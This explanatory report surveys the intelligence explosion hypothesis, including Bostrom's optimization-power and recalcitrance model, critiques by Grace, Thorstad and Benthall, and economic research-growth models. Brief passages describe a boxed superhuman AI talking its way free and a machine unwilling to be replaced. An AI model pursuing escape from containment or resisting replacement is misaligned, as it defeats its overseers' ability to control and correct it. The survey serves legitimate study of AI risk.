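# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and the unpredictability of superintelligent behaviour

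## What do "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence" mean?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the claim that such a rise could take AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge added that people could not forecast what happens after such machines arrive. Most of the subject's present vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).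 For decades this was speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build, but it has become a practical matter because AI companies now use their own models in research to develop new ones.

### From better designers to an explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. Good added a condition that later quotations often omit, which is that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

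The passage only implies the repetition, which the philosopher David Chalmers states explicitly in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something more intelligent than any machine people could design. Since people designed it, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the one after that. If every machine does what it is capable of doing, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

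This argument depends on several assumptions. Chalmers points out that intelligence must exist and be comparable between systems, or the phrase "more intelligent machine" has no clear meaning. The argument also assumes that nothing stops the machines from using their abilities. A war could wreck the industry they depend on, their owners might not want a successor, or governments might forbid the work. Finally, the improvements must be large and fast enough. A sequence can rise at every step and still stay under a ceiling, as 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on stays under 2. So even if each machine can beat its predecessor, the later ones may not leave people far behind, or may not do so quickly. The 1965 argument does not establish the size or speed of the improvements.

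Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), is more concrete. It argues that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more money. They could educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to describe scientific development far faster than any before it. He also recognised that the plan might fail if the machine was selfish and did not want to replace itself with a better one, in which case its owners could let it improve itself, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, though he thought it more likely than not that there was none.

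The intelligence explosion is often confused with what Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose that human-level AIs design computer processors, and that each doubling of processor speed takes two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four years, so speed in the model grows without limit as the four-year mark approaches. Physics rules out infinite speed but may allow machines far faster than brains. Designers could get much faster without getting any cleverer, or much cleverer without getting any faster, so either explosion could happen without the other.

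### A limit on forecasts

Vinge argued that runaway growth in intelligence would limit what humans can know about the future. Writing for a NASA symposium, he predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, whether through computers, networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology. He called this event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He argued mostly by analogy. People solve problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can simulate possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would, he argued, create a future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He added that science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, had already run into what he described as an opaque wall across the future.

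Good also hinted at this unpredictability in his 1965 paper. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But he expected a theory of the brain to explain part of the first machine's behaviour, and his argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on this remark.

The two claims are separate. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, criticised the habit of blending them. He distinguished the feedback loop of the intelligence explosion from what he called the event horizon. The strong form of the event-horizon claim is that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable once smarter-than-human minds exist, just as a person could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing at its level. He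 distinguished both ideas from a view he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that technology follows smooth curves which allow fairly precise forecasts. Yudkowsky argued that moderate versions of the three ideas support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 is forecasting a world that would be unpredictable under the strong event-horizon claim. They are also assuming that progress keeps its present pace, which it would not do in a real intelligence explosion.

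The intelligence explosion hypothesis is about how fast AI capability rises, while the unpredictability claim is about what an observer can know, so either could be true without the other. Human engineers improved chess programs over decades without an intelligence explosion, yet a weaker player still cannot reliably predict a program's next move. AI might also improve very fast while its makers understood its goals well enough to predict the outcomes it would bring about.

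Vinge himself did not keep to the strict reading. He predicted that locking up a superhuman machine would fail. If the machine thought a million times faster than its jailers, he had little doubt that within a few years of its own time, or a minute or two of theirs, it would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He did not say what the advice would be.

### What counts as superintelligence

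Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only intellects that are better than people across virtually the whole range of things people care about. This excludes calculators and chess programs, which beat people only at arithmetic and chess. He distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

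A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any present system across many very general domains. Companies and scientific fields are weak versions of the same thing. A world population 50% larger than today's would not qualify. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population, where some 700,000 people of Newton's or Einstein's calibre would be alive at once. A collective superintelligence does best on problems that people can split into parts and check separately.

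A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Its intelligence would exceed ours by at least as much as ours exceeds that of chimpanzees, elephants or dolphins. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and intensive training does not give a chimpanzee complex language. Vinge had earlier made a similar distinction between "weak" superhumanity, which is a human-equivalent mind running faster, and "strong" superhumanity. He doubted that a thousand years of dog thought at high speed would produce any human insight.

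The form a superintelligence takes affects how well people can predict its behaviour. A person with enough patience could in principle follow the reasoning of a speed superintelligence one step at a time, because each step is of a kind that people take. The reasoning of a quality superintelligence may include steps that people can't follow. Even with a speed superintelligence, people may not be able to follow the reasoning for long, since Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology to create the other two.

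A superintelligence need not be good, or even wise. On Bostrom's account, an organisation could solve almost any technical problem and still get a few of the largest questions entirely wrong.

### The loop and its speed

The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that engineers might build a "child machine" and educate it. Bostrom contrasts this machine, which learns while its basic design stays more or less fixed, with a seed AI, which can improve its own design. At first a seed AI might do so by trial and error or with its programmers' help, and later by understanding its own workings well enough to engineer new algorithms. A talent for programming and AI research might be enough to start with, even if the AI is not broadly capable.

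Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI system helps to produce a better one, which then does the same. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term very broadly. It applies whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, whether a system modifies itself or builds a new one from scratch, and whether the gains fizzle out or explode. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen without leading to an explosion. The rest of this report uses the term in the same way.

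Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three versions of this loop. A software intelligence explosion would need only better algorithms, data and code, with the stock of computer chips roughly fixed. The second type would also need AI to improve chip technology, and the third, called "full-stack", would need AI to speed up chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays because training a new model takes far less time than building a factory.

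Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In Bostrom's terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He says its pace depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving the system and how hard the system is to improve. The categories differ mainly in what people could do during the takeoff. Over decades they could negotiate treaties and train experts, but in a takeoff of a few hours they could rely only on preparations already made.

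### How today's systems come about

Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Today's leading systems are built on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on an enormous quantity of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The result is a language model, which developers train further on sample answers, ratings of its own answers, and tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or programs that must run. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a code editor and a web browser, that repeatedly takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. Developers choose the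 data, the training method and the tests, but they don't write the model's behaviour line by line, and they discover much of it afterwards.

These systems already do part of the work of building their successors. Ord's examples begin in 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. In 2022 AI designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. By 2026 AI was helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Usually a company's staff and models work together to produce the next model through a new round of training, rather than a lone seed AI rewriting itself.

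### Whether, when and what

Debates about the hypothesis often run together whether an explosion will happen, when it will happen and what the resulting system would do.

Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next. People who agree that machines will overtake humans can still disagree about this. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the 2014 book, collects some early doubts. The economist Robin Hanson held that "intelligence" means being good at many separate mental tasks, so no single improvement could raise all of it and no single project could pull far ahead of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that exponentially growing complexity might be a barrier for machines and humans alike. If Bengio is right, an explosion could not happen anywhere. Hanson's doubt applies only to a single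 project pulling far ahead, and is compatible with AI progress speeding up across the whole industry.

Forecasters have a poor record on dates. Good guessed 1978 in his earlier essay, and by 1965 thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. In 1996 Yudkowsky forecast a singularity by 2021, a date he later disowned. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. In 2010 Chalmers expected no human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. The missed dates are evidence against the forecasters' sense of timing, but not against Good's 1965 argument, which concerns what follows once an ultraintelligent machine exists. The wait for human-level AI also has no fixed relation to the length of the takeoff,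 so someone could consistently expect a very long wait followed by a takeoff that lasts days.

The question of what a superintelligent system would do arises even if machines overtake people slowly, with humans doing all the design work. Speed makes it harder to answer because, as Ord notes, larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. Asking what a person would do in the machine's place may not help much. Bostrom expected most AIs to be extremely alien and saw no reason to assume that love, hate or pride would motivate them. He wrote that before developers began training large models on much of what people have written, and it is still unsettled how far such training makes a machine's motives resemble ours.

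## How does Bostrom argue that a seed AI could set off an explosion?

Good's argument leaves open how much each machine would improve on the last, and how quickly. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to answer both questions. He imagines an AI that has just matched an ordinary adult in general reasoning, and asks how long it would take to become vastly more capable than all of humanity put together. He thinks it would probably take years at most, and possibly hours.

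Bostrom concedes that such an explosion may seem fanciful. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries or millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades or centuries, so history offers no precedent for so large a change in so short a time. He argues instead from an equation for how fast a system improves, and from claims about how each term in the equation would behave around human level.

### Effort divided by resistance

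The equation is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence (I) grows as optimization power (O) divided by recalcitrance (R), or dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of effort. A system improves quickly if a lot of skilled effort goes into it, if it is easy to improve, or both.

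The equation alone can't show that an explosion will happen. Bostrom calls it merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms, and it comes close to defining recalcitrance as effort divided by the resulting progress. The argument needs premises about O and R. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, wrote them out. In condensed form they are:

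1. Recalcitrance will fall or hold steady when AI reaches roughly human level.
2. People will put more effort into improving AI once it reaches that level.
3. Progress will then be fast enough to carry the AI to a crossover, the point beyond which it supplies most of its own improvement.
4. After the crossover, effort will grow with the AI's own ability.
5. Recalcitrance will not rise much between the crossover and superintelligence.

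Grace cites pages of the book for the claims about recalcitrance at human level, growing effort, and the feedback after the crossover, but not for the claims about reaching the crossover quickly and recalcitrance staying low afterwards.

### Why improvement might get easier at human level

Bostrom thinks recalcitrance is high for most ways of raising intelligence without machines. Better diets help only people who lack nutrients. Genetic selection takes effect only once children grow up. Enormous effort goes into improving organisations, but this raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

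Bostrom separates the difficulty of bringing a machine to human level from the difficulty of improving it beyond that level. The second step need not be harder, because it can involve a different kind of work. For example, engineers would need to scan a brain in extreme detail, perhaps with hundreds of machines, to make the first computer emulation of a human brain, but they could then improve it mainly by editing software.

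Bostrom gives three reasons why improvements in AI algorithms might produce unexpectedly fast progress. First, a single missing insight might hold up an otherwise complete project, so that the AI jumps past human level when someone finds it. Second, an AI might contain a general reasoning component that improves unnoticed because specialised techniques still give better answers. Once the general component overtook them, the whole system would start improving at that component's faster rate. Third, people may misjudge the scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky suggested that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks huge to us but is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so an AI could seem merely stupid for decades and then cross the human range within a month or so.

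In the discussion of the book, Grace pointed out that two of these considerations explain how observers could mistake low recalcitrance for high, not why it would be low. The missing insight would at least be a reason to expect low recalcitrance, but one could tell the same story about any technology, and it rarely comes true on a large scale.

Bostrom relies more on overhangs, which are stocks of useful resources that already exist when an AI becomes able to use them. A content overhang consists of things to learn. He imagines an AI that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at machine speed. It could master the Library of Congress within weeks and would then know far more than any person. A hardware overhang consists of computers. If the first human-level AI ran on a personal computer, its owners could spend a million dollars to multiply its computing power by thousands, either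 to speed it up or to run many copies. A program that already needed a supercomputer would cost far more to scale. Bostrom considers an algorithm overhang, a stock of ready-made improvements to the program itself, less likely.

Grace doubted that these stocks of unread text and unused hardware would still be there when an AI reached human level, because neither takes human-level intelligence to exploit. An AI that could read at enormous speed would probably have read most of the internet by then, and if hardware were cheap and useful, its developers would probably already be using a lot of it.

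On content, AI has developed as Grace expected. A language model learns from a vast body of human writing in its first stage of training, long before it can match people at everything they do. One participant in the discussion suggested that a machine might be unable to use text at all until it crossed some threshold, but conceded that this only replaces the overhang with an unexplained jump. A stronger reply is that an AI with vast knowledge and speed may lack only the quality of human reasoning. The first AI to reason as well as a human would then already be well past human ability overall, though this would not make the next improvement any easier.

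Some hardware overhang may also remain, since the chips that developers use to train a large model can later run many copies of it. But Grace observed that overhangs are one-off events. They could greatly raise an AI's ability, but something else would have to keep the growth going.

### The crossover

The other factor is the effort applied to improving the AI, which Bostrom calls optimization power. It comes from the AI itself, the rest of its project, and the outside world. A seed AI contributes very little at first. As it approaches human level, its promise attracts money, researchers and computers. At the crossover, the AI contributes more than the other two sources combined, and from then on any gain in its ability adds directly to the effort that produces the next gain.

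The world has more research talent than any one project, but Bostrom notes that most of this talent is working on other things. Occasionally a project has more talent in its field than the rest of the world, as the Manhattan Project did when it gathered a large share of the best physicists to build the atomic bomb.

Grace used Google to illustrate how far most organisations are from a crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so their next improvement comes only about 1.0005 times as fast. The feedback would be noticeable only if Google's products also cooked the staff's meals, drove their cars and organised their thoughts, because a 10% improvement in everything might then make them nearly 10% more productive.

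Extra effort may also produce less progress than the argument needs. Government funding for renewable energy in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, but Grace found surprisingly little sign of this in the measures of technical progress. This was a single example that Grace examined only briefly. Grace's broader objection was that projects often attract more money and staff without coming to rival the world as a source of their own inputs. The chapter does not estimate how much effort would grow or where the crossover lies.

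Bostrom also allows in an endnote that the crossover may be an interval rather than a moment, with the system outperforming outside researchers on more and more development tasks. This fits how staff and models now divide the work, and Ord notes that leading AI companies increasingly talk of having an AI do more of the designing and building of its successor.

### Same feedback, very different growth

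If the AI has passed the crossover and supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence (O = I), then whether its intelligence grows explosively depends on recalcitrance.

If recalcitrance is a constant k, the equation becomes dI/dt = I/k. Its solution is I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time.

If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = I², which describes hyperbolic growth. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion, so the formula gives infinite intelligence after a finite time.

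If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the AI's research ability improves exactly as fast as its research problems get harder, so dI/dt is constant. Growth is then only linear, and each doubling of I takes twice as long as the last. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, the information scientist Sebastian Benthall (2015) worked out a version of this case in which outside researchers also help, and found that the rate of growth still levels off at a constant.

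The table compares these cases and one in which recalcitrance rises more gently. The first doubling is assumed to take a year. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold increase.

| Recalcitrance | Growth | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | Infinite in finite time | Half as long as the last | Just under 2 years |
| Constant | Exponential | The same time | 10 years |
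| Rises as the square root of I | Between linear and exponential | About 1.4 times as long | About 75 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | Linear | Twice as long | 1,023 years |

The feedback loop is identical in every row, so self-improvement alone does not imply an explosion. Bostrom does discuss rising recalcitrance, although Benthall wrote that he never mentions the possibility. He compares research to a jigsaw puzzle, which starts easy with the corners and edges, becomes harder, and gets easier again near the end. He also says that a fast or moderate takeoff remains a real possibility if recalcitrance is constant or slightly increasing. The equation supports this if the increase is small enough. If recalcitrance rises as the tenth root of I, it doubles while intelligence grows a thousandfold, and ten doublings of intelligence take about 14 years instead of 10.

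Even exponential growth may be too slow to count as an explosion. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at a growth rate of 2% a year. Bostrom would reply that the doubling time could be extremely short, even seconds, if the AI improves itself by editing its software at electronic speed. But that is a further claim about how easy the software is to improve.

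### Borrowing a trend from computer chips

In Bostrom's numerical example, recalcitrance falls as the system improves. Before the crossover, outsiders apply a constant effort c and the system's capacity I doubles every 18 months. Since constant effort is producing ever larger absolute gains, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. At the crossover the AI's own effort equals c, so total effort has doubled, and from there dI/dt = (c + I)I. Under this equation, the next three doublings take 7.5 months, about 4.7 months and about 2.7 months. Capacity grows a thousandfold within 18 months of the crossover, and at 18 months the formula gives infinite capacity. Physical limits would intervene before then, and Bostrom offers the example only as an illustration.

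Bostrom based the 18-month doubling on advances in software combined with Moore's law, the historical trend of computing power per dollar doubling about every 18 months. Thorstad objects that the effort behind this trend grew, since by 2014 doubling chip capacity took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971. Bostrom had conceded in an endnote that the inputs rose, but he thought that adding software gains might make an 18-month doubling per unit of input plausible, though he did not give the figures.

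The eighteenfold rise in research effort weakens the example less than it seems to. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, growing about three-million-fold over the same period, so the research effort behind each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence were measured by the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen steeply.

Thorstad's stronger objection is that this is not what intelligence means. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

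How much this weakens Bostrom's argument depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess and Go players measure their strength by Elo rating, which predicts the expected score between two players from the difference in their ratings. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten. A steady gain in Elo is therefore an exponential gain in these odds. Research effort can also grow in proportion to hardware even if each AI gets no cleverer, because twice as many computers can run twice as many copies. But doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the rate of discovery, and economists' growth models include a term for this loss.

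Some critics doubt that any single quantity fits the equation. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on an effective altruism forum, accuses Bostrom of switching between two meanings of "intelligence". The first is the whole range of human mental abilities. A superintelligence in this sense would be better at designing AI, but these abilities may need separate improvements, in which case no single variable feeds back on itself. The second is a single general score. Growth in proportion to that score makes sense, but a high score might not bring skill at AI design. A reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once.

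This reply seems right, if incomplete, because the loop only requires improvement in the skills that AI research uses. The course notes *cs 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement* suggest a more concrete measure, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a fixed success rate and cost. This gives I a unit, but it does not establish that an AI which can handle tasks twice as long contributes twice as much to research, which O = I assumes.

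### Returns on reinvestment

The year before Bostrom's book appeared, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) described the same problem in terms of investment. An AI can use its mental work to obtain more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more mental work. Yudkowsky called the yield of this process the return on cognitive reinvestment, and asked whether it is high enough for the process to sustain itself.

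He introduced the idea with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The crucial number, k, is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes.

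The reaction in Fermi's pile grew that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Counting just the immediate neutrons, k was 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI could use some improvements at once, such as better code, while others would have to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as evidence about AI. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody understands the space of possible minds that well.

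One of three positions Yudkowsky described is an "intelligence fizzle", in which k is below 1. Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each further step of improvement, so work w might return only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first return is about 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AI gradually does more of the world's work, and growth speeds up everywhere without any one system getting far ahead of the others. An "intelligence explosion" requires k to be well above 1 for improvements that the AI can use immediately.

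Yudkowsky thought an explosion more likely. He argued that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds had not become exponentially harder to produce. He also argued that human progress is a poor guide to k, because people have never reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

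He called his summary of the evolutionary evidence incredibly oversimplified. The evidence also concerns natural selection, whereas the loop depends on how hard it is for engineers to find better minds. The point about brains is more persuasive because it identifies something an AI could do that no human society has done, but it doesn't show how much an AI would gain by doing it.

### One project or the whole economy

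Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view, roughly, to Hanson, with whom he had argued the matter at length on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is slang for an AI's very sudden rise.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that tools have always helped to make better tools, but such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. No more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

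The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had the right idea, a long head start and a plan to use its tools to improve its tools, but it did not become radically more productive, even at toolmaking. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

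Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop lacked recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. An AI that improves AI upgrades the designer, whereas a mouse saves an engineer some time but doesn't improve the brain that does the designing. A faster search engine similarly saves Google's staff 0.05% of their time.

Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about a system that can do the research itself, though it is better evidence about systems that only assist. Hanson's point about small insights still holds, because a lone AI would have to find thousands of them faster than everyone else combined. So far, many competing companies and researchers have advanced AI while borrowing one another's methods, as Hanson would expect, and AI itself does a growing part of the work, as Yudkowsky would expect.

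They disagreed less about speed than this suggests. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson had predicted that an economy with AI workers might take between a month and a year to double in size. That growth would be explosive by any historical standard, but it would be spread over the world, and the outside world's share of the optimization power would remain large.

### Limits on prediction

Benthall tried to determine how recalcitrance behaves for prediction, an ability that every intelligent system needs. He modelled a predictor that follows Bayes' theorem, P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H)/P(D), a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of data D. The predictor multiplies the prior probability of the hypothesis, P(H), by the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, P(D|H), and divides the result by the overall probability of the data, P(D).

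Such a system can improve in four ways. It can calculate the formula more accurately, but only until the calculation is exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could use a better prior, but a prior is by definition what the system believes before it has data, so it has no intelligent way of choosing a new one. Or it can obtain better data, which requires interacting with the outside world. Benthall concluded that a system that only rewrites its own code will soon run out of improvements, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can obtain data and hardware.

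This is a good objection to the idea that an AI could transform itself while cut off from the outside world, but it is weaker against Bostrom's scenario, in which the AI can buy computers and read the internet. Benthall listed the recalcitrance of data as unknown and did not consider his own argument decisive.

A ceiling also matters only if people are already close to it. Kaj Sotala makes this point in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), using results from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Predictions of political events were scored from 0 (perfect) to 2, with random guessing at 0.5. After a year the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 against 0.37 for the others, and by the end of the second year they had reached 0.07. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were as accurate as other participants' forecasts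 100 days ahead. They also outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data, despite having no special expertise in most of the subjects. If some people can beat others by this much with less information, ordinary human prediction is well short of the limit.

Sotala's sources also support part of Benthall's case. People become expert only where the world is regular enough and they get clear, rapid feedback. Weather forecasters become expert, while experts who predict long-term politics do no better than untrained newspaper readers. An AI would also get little feedback in such fields. But a seed AI mainly needs to predict which changes will make an AI better, and it can test many of those changes within hours or days.

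### Can the growth last?

Thorstad mainly objects that an explosion needs fast growth to continue over many rounds of improvement. World population, for example, grew exponentially or even faster for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad accepts that emulations would improve quickly at first, that more data helps and that hardware can be scaled up, but he denies that this shows recalcitrance would stay low for long enough. Good ideas usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and he argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not change this, because the difficulty lies in the problems.

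He adds that a single bottleneck could slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth does not speed up, the process runs only ten times as fast. Mining, building factories and generating electricity all take time. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel considered seven possible bottlenecks, including hardware, experiments and investment, and judged them unlikely to be significant. Yudkowsky replied more generally that an intelligent agent looks for ways around whatever is slowing it down, unlike uranium bricks, which do not resist when someone inserts a rod that absorbs neutrons.

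An agent that looks for a way around an obstacle may not find one, so this reply makes lasting bottlenecks less likely but does not rule them out. Physical limits are a weaker objection, because AI could far surpass human ability before growth levels off. Whether it would depends on how fast research problems get harder compared with how fast AI researchers multiply and improve.

Thorstad also argues that such an extraordinary claim starts with a low probability and so needs strong evidence, which neither Chalmers nor Bostrom supplies. Bostrom admits that the shape of the recalcitrance curve "is not yet well characterized" and does not rule out a slow takeoff. His premises make an explosion a serious possibility. But to show that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, as he believes, he would need measurements of how recalcitrance changes as AI improves, which he did not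 have in 2014.

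## Under what conditions does self-improvement accelerate without limit?

Bostrom's equation leaves open how recalcitrance changes as AI improves. Recent work borrows a model that economists use for all kinds of research. It replaces the unknown curve with two numbers: λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The model gives the exact condition under which progress keeps accelerating, and when that condition holds, it also gives a date on which AI becomes infinitely good. Ord is not sure whether anyone in the field believes this would really happen. The model must fail before that date, and how far AI gets depends on where and why it fails.

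### A model of research

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. Economists call it semi-endogenous, because research within the model produces new technology but lasting growth also needs a growing supply of researchers from outside it. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the equation is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. One simple version uses the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms had cut that time by a factor of 700 by 2026.

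Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives a percentage growth rate of E^λ / A^β, so when β is above 0, the same team achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year as the software gets better.

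In Bostrom's terms, E^λ is the optimization power and A^(β−1) is the recalcitrance. If β lies between 0 and 1, recalcitrance falls as A grows, even though ideas are getting harder to find. Both can be true because Bostrom counts the effort needed for each absolute gain, while economists count the effort needed for each percentage gain. Bostrom and Thorstad could therefore draw opposite lessons from the same history of computer chips.

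A fixed team of human researchers can't sustain exponential growth in this model. If β is 1, for example, the team adds the same amount to A every year, so growth of 100% in the first year becomes 50% in the second and 33% in the third. The team has to grow to keep the percentage steady, and the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research effort, measures how fast. Each time research labour doubles, software can double r times before the growth rate drops back to where it was.

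### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed. If A measures how efficiently AI runs, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = c × A^λ × A^(1−β) = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of the software now supplies one doubling of research labour, which pays for r further doublings of the software. If r is above 1, the process more than pays for itself and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, although the software never stops improving.

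We can write the whole exponent as p = 1 + λ − β. Ord calls this exponent r, so readers who move between the papers can easily confuse it with the ratio r = λ/β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but they are otherwise different quantities. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, while p − 1, which equals λ − β, determines how sharply.

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. They multiply the elasticities of the links in a feedback loop to find its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops that lead from better software to faster improvement. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1. In the simple model the total is p, which is the sum of 1 − β from existing software's direct effect on further progress and λ from the AI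 labour that software supplies.

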